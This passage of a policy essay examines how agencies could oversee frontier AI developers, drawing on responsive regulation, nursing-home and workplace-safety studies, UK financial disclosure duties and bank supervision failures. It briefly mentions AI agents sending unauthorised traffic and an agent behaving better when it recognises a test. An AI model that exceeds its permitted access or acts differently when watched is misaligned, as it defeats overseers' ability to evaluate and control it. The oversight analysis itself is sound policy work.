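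The intermediate steps matter because the deterrent effect of a threat depends on how likely the agency is to carry it out. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. The station knows that the regulator could not do this over a minor offence. A $1 billion sanction that an agency would use in one case out of a thousand has an expected cost of $1 million to a firm caught breaking the rules. A $50 million sanction that it would use half the time has an expected cost of $25 million. The export controls that the US Commerce Department used to block two Anthropic models were a similarly drastic sanction, and would be hard to justify over a late or incomplete safety report.

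A step-by-step approach can also discourage firms from delaying. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a firm may resist a rule even when obeying it would be worthwhile, because negotiating postpones the cost of complying and might reduce it. Escalating penalties and more frequent inspections can cancel out the gain from waiting.

Persuasion can also help an agency get information it lacks. In the inspections Braithwaite observed, coal mine safety directors and directors of nursing would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point out the files that proved it. Inspectors who arrived looking for offenders learned much less. A friendly manner can therefore raise p, although Ayres and Braithwaite add that informants also talk because they fear punishment themselves. An AI company's safety researchers may be in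 a similar position. They may know about a problem they have failed to persuade the company to fix, and a request from an official would strengthen their case.

Braithwaite recommends relying heavily on persuasion in industries that change faster than detailed rules can. He and colleagues had classified 96 Australian regulators, and *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes a group of them that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. One was the central bank, which could take over other banks. He called such agencies "benign big guns" but said the data could not show whether they achieved more than the others.

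Most bodies that oversee AI have only part of such a pyramid. The American testing centre has the base, and California's attorney general has some of the upper steps. Agencies could share a pyramid, so that a body with expertise can pass a case to one with legal power. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reached this view from fieldwork in England, which suggested that several linked overseers are harder to defeat than one. For this to work, the developer must believe that the second body will act, but it may then stop talking freely to the first.

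### The nursing home studies

The most detailed tests of these ideas come from Australia. The federal government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes in 1987, after inspectors and journalists found neglected and undernourished residents. Teams of at least two people, including a trained nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home, rated it on every standard and discussed the results with its staff. Researchers followed 410 homes around four large cities, interviewed the directors of nursing who ran them, and compared the ratings with those from a second inspection, usually 18 to 20 months later.

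*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) found that nursing homes' compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. It recommends starting with dialogue and trust, then using tougher measures against firms that abuse that trust. But inspectors were also more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the association could arise because a home's poor prospects caused the distrust.

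*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) gives a better idea of the size of such effects. Its main analysis covered 192 homes and adjusted for each home's first rating, so that it measured change. Inspectors' answers about how often they used praise, for instance by giving credit for improvements, were scored on a scale. Each extra point was associated with meeting 0.62 more standards at the second inspection, with a standard error of 0.19. A team that used praise one standard deviation (2.43 points) more than average would thus expect a home to meet about 1.5 more of the 31 standards. That is a useful gain from something free, though inspectors whose homes tend to improve will also have more to praise.

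Managers' overall sense that the process had been fair was strongly correlated with their satisfaction but had no significant effect on compliance. Having some influence over the inspection and its result was the only element of fairness that predicted improvement. Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge that managers with such influence might have talked inspectors into higher ratings. They think this can't be the whole explanation, because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

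Fear of punishment explained little of the homes' compliance. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai asked the 410 directors to estimate how likely the government was to discover continued breaches of six standards, how likely each possible sanction was, and how severe it would be. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding. Directors who thought detection likely ran somewhat more compliant homes, but the perceived likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. The same was true of owners and profit-making homes, where one would expect money to matter most. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), which followed the homes over time, again found partial support for an effect of detection.

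The simple condition doesn't predict this, because a larger F should matter whenever p is above zero. One explanation is that being found out brings embarrassment or lost reputation whatever the official penalty, in which case V and m would matter most. Another is that directors found the questions hard. A minority told interviewers that their probabilities were wild guesses, and such random errors tend to hide real effects.

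The research also supports the point about future contact. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), from the same project, looked at inspectors who made clear that they disapproved of a breach but still treated the manager with respect. Compliance rose where the home and the inspection team already had a relationship and depended on each other, but the approach had no effect where they had no such link. Compliance fell after inspectors stigmatised managers.

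### Cooperation and penalties in workplace safety

Research on the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) measures a more concrete outcome, injuries to workers. Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, compared enforcement across American states and found that cooperation made it more effective at reducing injury rates. He also found that the groups that benefited from the policy opposed and undermined cooperation. He argues that this was partly because they found a cooperative agency harder to control. A union can see when an inspector imposes a fine, but it can't easily tell whether a friendly conversation was good judgement or a favour to the employer.

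Plant-level data give less support for persuasion. According to *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, a panel study by Scholz and the economist Wayne Gray, injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but inspections without a penalty had no apparent effect. Since inspectors reached and penalised relatively few plants, all OSHA enforcement reduced injuries in the sample by only about 2%.

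Scholz and Gray (1997), in *Can government facilitate cooperation?*, compared routine inspections with those prompted by a worker's complaint, using data on 6,842 plants from 1979 to 1985. Routine inspections still reduced injuries only when OSHA imposed a penalty, while complaint inspections reduced them with or without one. Scholz and Gray suggest that managers learn about their workers' distrust from a complaint, and that the inspection helps the two sides reach an agreement.

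The two bodies of evidence are more consistent than they first appear. Ayres and Braithwaite never proposed persuasion without penalties, and the OSHA results show what happens when an inspector with no inside information imposes no penalty. The OSHA results also suggest that gentle methods work best when someone inside the firm has already identified the problem. An agency without its own testers can at least make it easy and safe for employees to contact it.

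Neither set of studies was an experiment, and Braithwaite and colleagues say they could not run randomised trials of the nursing home methods. The wider field has the same weakness. Braithwaite's work borrows an estimate from Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey if the threat to the dishonest 5% is credible. *Building Better Compliance* calls this estimate an aphorism and complains that corporate law enforcement still relies too much on such hunches.

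### From many small firms to a few large ones

Braithwaite and Makkai chose to study Australian nursing homes partly because a typical home had about 40 employees and a director who controlled nearly everything, and a study of deterrence needs a manager who can act on the threat. They warn that in larger organisations top managers often don't know about decisions to break the law. At a frontier developer, the policy staff who deal with an agency may be sincere and still not know what a research team has found. Good relations with the policy staff don't guarantee honesty from the researchers, so officials need contacts at several levels.

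The agency also has to recognise bad behaviour before it can respond to it. Nursing home inspectors could see a bedsore, and two of them would nearly always give the same rating. A technically weak agency has no comparable way to tell whether a developer's safety report is complete. If it wrongly judged one honest report in ten to be evasive, an honest developer would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten reports without an undeserved reprimand. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) argues that the strategy's success depends on the regulator's ability to align the law and people's sense of right and wrong. Firms are unlikely to accept a reprimand as deserved if they think the official didn't understand the report.

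Large firms can also fight back, and a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford many lawyers. Braithwaite and colleagues accompanied inspectors to an American nursing home with rodent droppings, untrained staff and a month of missing medication records. The inspectors thought it probably ought to close. But a lawyer had recently given them such a hard time over another case that they couldn't face a repeat, so they responded weakly.

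Sanctions seemed to have less effect on the company Bupa because it runs a large chain of Australian nursing homes. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reports that officials found a serious risk to residents in 22 of its homes. They sanctioned 13, withholding funding and banning new residents, but according to media reports the management did little. A ban on admissions that would threaten a small operator's whole business affects only a few of a chain's sites, and the government can't close the chain without finding new homes for thousands of people. Officials would face a similar problem with an AI developer if hospitals, banks and government departments used its models every day.

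An agency that oversees only a few firms does have some advantages. The same officials and executives meet repeatedly, which makes future goodwill more valuable, and reporters cover every serious lapse. Braithwaite had earlier interviewed executives of large companies that had been through scandals, and found that they cared deeply about their reputations even where the scandal had done little damage to profits. A frontier developer also has to recruit from a small pool of researchers, many of whom care about safety. On balance, the field studies support the advice to start politely and keep a usable penalty in reserve, but an AI agency should not expect effects of the same size as those in nursing homes.

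### Promises that no one can enforce

AI developers' voluntary commitments are a more direct test of how far reputation alone can hold them to their promises. From July 2023, the White House collected safety commitments from 16 companies, with no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade each company's public disclosures on eight commitments. The average company earned a little over half the available marks, and OpenAI did best, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that someone would need to steal to copy it. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

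These scores measure visible compliance, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit. Since developers want to prevent theft anyway, and some secrecy about security is sensible, the low scores probably exaggerate how often companies broke this promise. But they also show how little an outsider could verify two years after the companies made it. When nobody can see whether a firm has kept its word, p is close to zero, and the firm's reputation gives it hardly any reason to keep it.

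Anthropic's promise to pause was more demanding. In its safety policy, first published in 2023, the company committed to holding back more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

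Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's own leaders also judge whether the new conditions are met, and an agency would find it hard to prove them wrong. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but competitors were always likely to carry on, and a promise to pause regardless of them has value only if Anthropic keeps it when they do.

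The cooperation condition explains the change fairly well. The cost of keeping the promise, g, includes what a company would lose by falling behind its rivals, and it had grown enormously since 2023 as the market expanded. Everyone would notice a broken promise to pause, so p was close to 1. But there was no fine, so breaking the promise would lose the company only goodwill, while keeping it could cost billions of dollars. Anthropic probably lost less goodwill by openly changing the policy before having to apply it than it would have by breaking the promise later.

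That openness is useful to an agency because it tells officials that they can no longer rely on the promise. They might not have found out if the company had quietly ignored it. Still, a developer that reliably tells the truth may be unreliable about keeping a burdensome promise, which demands much more of it than honesty does. Agencies that depend on goodwill should therefore ask for promises that remain easy to keep when competition intensifies. For example, a developer could easily keep a commitment to give 60 days' notice before weakening a safety policy, and officials with no technical knowledge could tell at once if it didn't.

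## Supervision and the duty to cooperate

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it, but a firm cannot drop a legal duty so easily. British financial firms have a legal duty to be open with their regulators, even about matters that no official has thought to ask about. Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the UK, requires a firm to be "open and cooperative" with its regulators and to tell the FCA about "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice".

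In an ordinary investigation, officials need a suspicion before they start and some idea of which documents to demand. Principle 11 instead requires the firm to work out what officials would want to know and tell them. This is particularly useful to a technically weak agency, because the firm's specialists will usually find a problem first.

### What a firm must volunteer

In the FCA's rulebook, *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* gives examples of what a firm should report. They include plans that could significantly change its risks, such as launching a new type of product or handing important work to a contractor, and any significant failure in its systems or controls. Guidance added in June 2026 sets numerical thresholds for part of this duty. A firm should now report anything it thinks may harm at least 40% of a product's customers, cost the firm £10 million or more in compensation,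 or cost each of two or more consumers over £10,000.

The FCA expects to hear about such matters early, before the firm makes any internal or external commitments. A separate rule requires the firm to notify the FCA immediately of the most serious matters, including anything that could have serious financial consequences for other firms or the UK financial system. This rule applies once the firm has information that "reasonably suggests" such an event may have happened or may happen in the foreseeable future, even if the firm is not yet certain.

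A similar duty might have brought officials into the Hugging Face incident sooner. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report only serious incidents might not have applied in May, but a duty to report significant control failures probably would have, although someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise that the failure was significant.

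The duty to cooperate gives a firm some reason not to look for problems, because it can report only what it knows. Unless the law also requires the test, a developer can choose not to test whether its model deceives users and so have no result to disclose.

### Penalties for staying silent

In March 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA was about to replace, fined companies in the insurance group Prudential £30 million for not telling it about a planned takeover. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013), Prudential was negotiating in early 2010 to buy AIA, the Asian arm of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion from its shareholders, which would have been a British record. Prudential's directors saw a leak as the main risk to the deal and thought one might come from the FSA. Their adviser, Credit Suisse, recommended approaching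 the FSA by 3 February.

On 12 February, two Prudential executives attended their annual strategy meeting with the FSA. Officials asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital. The executives discussed Asia at length without mentioning the bid. Prudential told the FSA about the bid on 27 February, after the news had appeared in the press. When the FSA announced the fines, it said this delay had left officials little time to decide whether to suspend Prudential's shares.

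The deal collapsed in June 2010. The FSA punished Prudential for failing to keep the regulator informed, which had created a significant risk that officials would make the wrong decision. The FSA did not have to show that any customer had lost money, and it accepted that the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless.

Prudential objected that Principle 11 was too vague to support a fine and that the bid had been too uncertain to report. The FSA replied that a deal's potential impact mattered as much as its likelihood. It accepted that it could punish a firm only if the firm should reasonably have realised that it had to disclose, and that it could not punish conduct that its own guidance permitted. Prudential took the case to a tribunal but withdrew, so the tribunal never ruled on these arguments. An AI developer would probably also argue that a worrying but preliminary test result was too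 uncertain to report. By the FSA's reasoning, the developer should report even an unlikely danger if the possible damage is great enough.

The Bank of Scotland case shows that the duty extends to suspicions. The FCA (2019) fined the bank £45.5 million, reduced from £65 million because it settled early, for failing to disclose its suspicions of fraud between 2007 and 2009. The FCA said this delayed its own investigation and that of the police. To establish the breach, the FCA had to show what the bank suspected and whom it told, which is easier than proving a complicated fraud.

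Punishing concealment can also make a penalty much more likely. Suppose a developer hides a flaw that has a 5% chance of causing visible harm, and an agency could trace that harm to the flaw half the time. If the law punishes only harm, the developer faces a 2.5% chance of a penalty. If the law punishes concealment, and there is a 20% chance that an employee or a later document request will expose it, the chance of a penalty is at least 20%, even if the flaw never hurts anyone. The agency does not have to understand how the flaw works to prove that the developer knew about it and kept quiet.

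The British penalties were slow and, for companies of this size, small. Prudential's £30 million fine was about 0.2% of the sum it had planned to raise and came three years after the meeting. Bank of Scotland's came more than ten years after the period in question. Executives may worry more about penalties that name them. The FSA censured Prudential's chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, for being "knowingly concerned" in the breach. Mishcon de Reya's *Silence Isn't Golden* (2026) reports that the FCA decided that year to fine the chief executive of a small investment bank £99,600 for failing to disclose foreign investigations into him, a decision he has challenged before a tribunal. The paper also points to the FCA's routine checks of public sources, which cost little and need no technical expertise.

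Most cases are much less dramatic. The National Law Review counted 27 companies and individuals in a single month whose penalties involved a breach of Principle 11, and most of the companies had committed seemingly minor administrative lapses.

### From routine reports to formal sanctions

The duty to volunteer information works alongside regular contact between the firm and its supervisors. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has dedicated teams for the largest American banking groups. In 2014, 15 to 20 people worked exclusively on each of the eight most important ones.

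Bank supervisors start with reports. Large banks send them figures daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading these. An AI developer could similarly report its security incidents, its largest training runs, and how often its monitoring software caught AI agents breaking rules. An official could ask about a sudden jump in one of these numbers without understanding its cause.

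Supervisors also meet regularly with people at every level of the bank, from directors to specialists, and can ask for more information between meetings. Under the FCA's guidance on Principle 11, a firm should answer reasonable questions "truthfully, fully and promptly" and hand over documents on request. FCA rules also require the firm to let officials into its premises during business hours, with or without notice. Breaking these rules is not a crime, and the FCA cannot use them to force entry. If a firm does not cooperate, the FCA can use separate legal powers to demand information, appoint investigators or apply for a warrant.

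Bank supervisors mostly check how well a bank manages its own risks. They examine the underlying data more closely when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's summaries are misleading. For an AI developer, this might mean repeating a safety test that had a surprising result.

When supervisors find a problem, they usually tell managers to fix it and set a deadline. This informal correction can have considerable force. After Prudential announced its takeover, it agreed not to publish the document offering new shares until the FSA had confirmed that it did not intend to object. Prudential could not satisfy officials about the group's finances in time for the planned date of 5 May, so publication slipped to 18 May. The FSA had not issued an order, but the delay added to the speculation surrounding the deal. If informal correction fails, supervisors can issue formal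 orders and then impose increasingly severe sanctions, as in the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite describe.

### What a non-specialist can judge

Supervisors often ask how a firm reached a decision. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues, economists who studied the Federal Reserve's supervisory teams, give the example of asking a bank, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A supervisor who could not rebuild the bank's financial models can still notice that nobody has a good answer.

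Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to make such questions easier to ask by recording every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether the company could still reverse it. It would later add the outcome.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent, and a tester has warned that the agent behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. An official who could not run the test can still check whether the person approving the release has seen the warning and answered it in writing. The official can also ask whether the tester's pay or promotion depends on the release going ahead. If nobody has answered the warning, the official has good reason to ask for a delay.

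Agencies can also learn from simple counts. If staff formally objected to 40 decisions in a year and managers changed none of them, either the objections were weak or the managers were ignoring them. Reading a few of the objections should show which. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building takes four months and checking takes six, the next model could be ready before anyone has finished checking the current one. They treat the comparison only as a warning sign, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

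A decision can be bad even if its record is in good order. Staff might add objections afterwards to make the decision look contested, or everyone consulted might share the same mistaken belief. These checks are therefore better at catching carelessness and suppressed dissent than honest scientific error.

Officials can also pose as customers. The FCA sends people to pose as consumers and records what firms tell them, because it is hard to find out later what a salesperson said to a real customer. An AI agency could buy ordinary accounts and check whether a model refuses the requests that its developer says it refuses. Officials would learn nothing this way about models that only employees can use, but they would need no special access and little expertise.

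### Supervising AI developers

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that this approach suits AI because officials do not yet know which rules to write. He proposes that legislatures ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and could then read internal documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about powerful models a developer was using internally.

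Wills expects supervisors to gain expertise from this access, but he also wants them to start with enough to deal meaningfully with developers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full version of his argument, recommends supervision only where no other approach would work, the aim justifies the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. An agency with very little expertise might not meet the last condition.

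In a stronger version, a permanent, dedicated team would receive information continuously and get to know each company, as supervisors of the largest American banks do. The main argument for this is that some of the greatest dangers may arise while a developer is using a new model internally, long before a review timed for its release. Unpredictable questions are also harder to game than a standard form. Such supervision is expensive, but only a handful of American companies work at the frontier, and a levy on them could pay for it.

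Supervising five developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 100 people, two to three times the size of the EU AI Office's safety team. The UK institute already has about 75 to 100 technical staff, so hiring enough people is possible.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the law start with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Developers would decide how to comply, and might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Regulators and independent experts would closely oversee compliance, and rules could become more specific as regulators learned what works.

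The weakest assumption here is that regulators can judge a developer's practices much more easily than they can write detailed rules. People can often find gaps in arguments they could not have written, but a technically weak agency may be unable to tell whether the evidence is sound. It might then accept whatever the developer already does, as McCarty's model of complex industries predicts. Schuett and colleagues recognise the problem and want governments to build expertise urgently. They also note that American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and moving towards principles later.

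Broad principles also leave room for disputes like Prudential's. Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers are rich enough to cope with the uncertainty. This is probably true, but rich companies can also afford to dispute what a principle means.

The law must also define which companies it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it should cover large developers as a whole rather than particular models. Several proposed laws would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below this threshold and still outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Some dangers also do not come from a particular model, such as a company failing to protect a research secret or quietly abolishing an internal safety committee.

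Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. An agency could check this mainly with accountants. A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one. The more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models made by smaller companies. They also argue that the law should apply before a model shows dangerous properties, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to look for them.

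| Proposal | Powers the agency needs | Expertise it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | Access to documents, staff and meetings; discretion to delay or change releases and revoke licences | Enough to deal meaningfully with developers, growing with experience |
| Continuous and dedicated supervision | The same, with frequent data and a permanent team for each company | Close knowledge of each company; the ability to repeat some of its tests |
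| Schuett and colleagues | Binding principles, investigative powers and discretion to correct bad practices | The ability to judge a safety case, at first with outside help |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | A legal threshold based on the company; duties could range from disclosure to constant inspection | Little to decide who is covered; the rest depends on the duties |

These proposals mostly fit together, since a law could use a spending threshold to decide which companies it covers, set broad principles for them, and have supervisors check that they comply. All but the lightest form of company regulation would require powers that the American and British testing bodies lack.

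Access without such powers falls short of supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the commitment but object that a bank supervisor can order changes, and that a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it.

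### What officials knew before banks failed

Bank supervisors have had far more access and experience than any AI agency, and banks they supervised have still failed. In some cases officials missed the problem, and in others they found it but did too little.

From 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, supervised the five largest American investment banks through a voluntary programme. The banks let the SEC examine their whole corporate groups, and in return could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. One of them, Bear Stearns, ran out of cash in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it in an emergency sale.

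That September, the SEC's inspector general reported that staff had seen many warning signs at Bear Stearns, including heavy borrowing, too many mortgage investments and poor risk management, but had not made the bank reduce its risks. SEC managers disputed the report, and the bank had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The SEC had mainly failed to act, but it had also misunderstood the danger, because those requirements did not allow for lenders refusing even well-secured loans. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month. He said that voluntary regulation did not work and that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the SEC's position.

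The FSA mostly failed to find out about the risks at Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. After those markets froze in 2007, the bank's customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal review, published in March 2008, found that supervisors had not pressed managers about how the business would cope if market conditions changed. The FSA had also allowed three years between full assessments, put too few people on the case and made poor use of risk information it already held.

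Principle 11 was in force throughout, but it could not make up for the supervisors' lack of curiosity. Northern Rock's dependence on the markets was public knowledge, and an official with no training in finance could have asked what would happen if lenders stopped lending. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, called the supervision unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

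Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and in March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review, published the following month, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. Supervisors also had not made the bank fix the problems they did find quickly enough. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

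The review partly blamed a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement before they acted. Its author, Michael Barr, was the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, and he traced some of this culture to policies that predated his tenure. That part of the explanation deserves some caution, though the number of unresolved findings does not depend on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar failure in Switzerland, where the regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

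An agency that fails to find problems needs more staff, better questions or better tests, but one that finds problems and fails to act on them may need deadlines that bind its own officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written procedure for raising concerns at AI developers, with a time limit at each step. An agency could apply the same idea to itself. For example, if a developer had not fixed a serious security flaw within 60 days, the case would go automatically to a senior official, who would have to order action or give written reasons for waiting.

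These cases are a poor guide to how often supervision succeeds, because investigators write reports about banks that fail, while a private warning that prevents a failure usually stays confidential. The cases do show that officials can have excellent access and still hesitate to act. An AI agency that could not check its own suspicions would have even more reason to hesitate.

### Capture and its remedies

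Supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in private, so outsiders find it hard to tell good judgement from favouritism. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* distinguishes three kinds of regulatory capture. Material capture works through rewards such as political donations and well-paid jobs. Cultural capture happens when officials come to see the firm's staff as colleagues, defer to their status or feel loyal to them. In information capture, the firm overwhelms officials with complex material or shows them only the evidence that suits it. A technically weak agency is especially vulnerable to information capture.

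The usual remedy for material capture is a cooling-off period of several years before supervisors can work for a firm they supervised. The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of such jobs makes supervisors more lenient. Von Knebel reports that some studies found firms preferred to hire officials who had been tougher than average, which would give officials a reason to be competent and strict. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. A cooling-off period should reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it also makes government jobs less attractive to the AI specialists whom agencies already struggle to hire.

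To limit cultural capture, agencies can move supervisors to a different firm at least every five years. If a new supervisor needs a year to understand a company, the team spends about a fifth of its time learning. Rotation also breaks up relationships, which the Australian nursing home research suggests can be useful. Agencies can instead do more of the work away from the firm's offices, or appoint someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

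Several agencies can also supervise the same firm, which makes it harder for the firm to capture them all. But they may still fail to act forcefully. Silicon Valley Bank had both a federal and a state supervisor, and neither made it fix its problems in time.

The best protection against information capture is a source of knowledge that the firm does not control. Von Knebel notes that Canada's energy regulator pays non-industry groups and individuals to prepare evidence and take part in hearings, and that two Peruvian regulators publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment on a proposed rule. The duty of openness can also help, because the FCA makes the firm responsible for communicating matters "properly and clearly". A firm could hardly defend itself by pointing to a warning buried in thousands of pages.

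There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies works. For a technically weak AI agency, the most promising may be to examine one issue at several companies at once, as bank supervisors increasingly did after the 2008 financial crisis. For example, officials could ask every frontier developer how it decides when an AI agent may run without a person watching. They would learn about the technology by comparing the answers, and no single company would control what they learned.

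## Official requests and pressure without formal rules

A bank that ignores a supervisor's informal warning knows that a formal order may follow. Companies sometimes also comply with requests from officials who cannot issue such an order. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. OpenAI complied, although neither office has the power to ban a product.

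### Why a firm obeys

A request has force when officials, or their colleagues elsewhere in government, control something the developer needs, such as a permit, a contract or access to foreign customers, and the developer expects to lose more by refusing than by obeying. Suppose that obeying would cost the developer c, that officials would retaliate against a refusal with probability q, and that retaliation would cost the developer L. A developer that cares only about money will obey if c ≤ qL. If a two-week delay costs $100 million and an order blocking the model would cost $1 billion, it will accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries at least a 10% chance of such an order. Officials don't have to state the threat, because the developer can make this calculation itself.

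This condition is similar to the earlier one for honest reporting, but it doesn't include the chance of discovery because officials can see at once whether a developer has released a model. They may never learn that it hid a test result. Pressure therefore gives a technically weak agency more control over releases than over what the developer tells it.

Retaliation also harms the official, for example through a lawsuit or complaints from the firm's customers, and it comes too late to change the firm's decision. An official who expected to make only one request would often let a refusal pass. But if other firms are watching, retaliation can make them more likely to obey later requests. Suppose the harm to the official is 5 points, and each later request that a firm obeys is worth 1 point. If retaliating raises the chance of obedience from 30% to 80%, the official gains half a point per later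 request, so retaliation is worthwhile only if the official expects to make more than ten. There are few frontier developers, but each releases new models often, so officials who want to influence releases can expect to make many requests.

### The Governor's eyebrows

Bankers in the City of London, Britain's financial district, long treated the disapproval of the Governor of the Bank of England as final. In *The Governor's eyebrows*, Fildes (1981) wrote that the Governor's raised eyebrows were proverbially the most powerful force in the City. He attributed their power to custom, respect and mutual convenience rather than law.

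Until 1974 the Bank of England watched only two groups of firms closely, according to *Supervision and central banking*, an April 1987 speech by its deputy governor, George Blunden. Discount houses, which traded short-term debt, had privileged access to the Bank. Accepting houses guaranteed such debt, and the Bank would deal in the debt they had guaranteed. In return, both groups let the Bank watch their business closely and accepted its requirements.

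The structure of British banking also helped. By the middle of the century, five banks held about three-quarters of all bank assets, and they cooperated more than they competed. In 1918 the banks had agreed to seek the Treasury's approval before merging, although no law required it, and mergers then became much rarer. The Bank also had legal power in reserve. A 1946 act let it issue directions to banks if the Treasury authorised them, but it never did.

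The Bank paid much less attention to the "secondary" banks, smaller lenders that grew quickly after the government relaxed credit controls in 1971. Many had lent heavily against property, and in late 1973 several came close to default. The Bank and the large banks organised a rescue, known as the Lifeboat, for those that were short of cash but still solvent. In August 1974 the Bank introduced voluntary supervision for nearly every firm that took deposits. According to Blunden, the government department previously responsible for protecting depositors could not have acted without new legislation.

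Banks had their own reasons to volunteer. Those in the Lifeboat hoped that supervision would reassure their depositors, and some of the others hoped it would keep them out of the Lifeboat. Blunden doubted that this willingness would have outlasted the crisis. He thought it even less likely that the largest banks, which did not have to file the new reports for the first year or so, would have accepted supervision without the government's promise of a law. The Banking Act 1979 gave the Bank statutory powers nearly four years after that promise.

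In 1981 the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank openly defied the convention. The Royal Bank of Scotland had agreed to merge with Standard Chartered, a British bank that did most of its business overseas, and the Bank of England had approved. The Hongkong and Shanghai Bank wanted to offer more. Its chairman, Michael Sandberg, met the Governor four times in ten days, and he made a bid even though officials had told him that the Bank of England would not approve a bid for a bank unless both sides agreed to it.

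Sandberg's bank did not depend on the Governor's goodwill the way a discount house did. It dominated banking in Hong Kong, where it was, according to Fildes, the nearest thing to a central bank, and it had bypassed New York State's banking regulator to buy a bank there. The Bank of England asked ministers for legal power to control foreign takeovers of British banks, but a cabinet committee shelved the idea. In January 1982 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which had statutory authority to investigate mergers, found that both bids were against the public interest, and the government blocked them. The Bank of England therefore had to rely on other bodies' legal powers to stop the bid it opposed, and the government's decision also stopped the merger it had supported.

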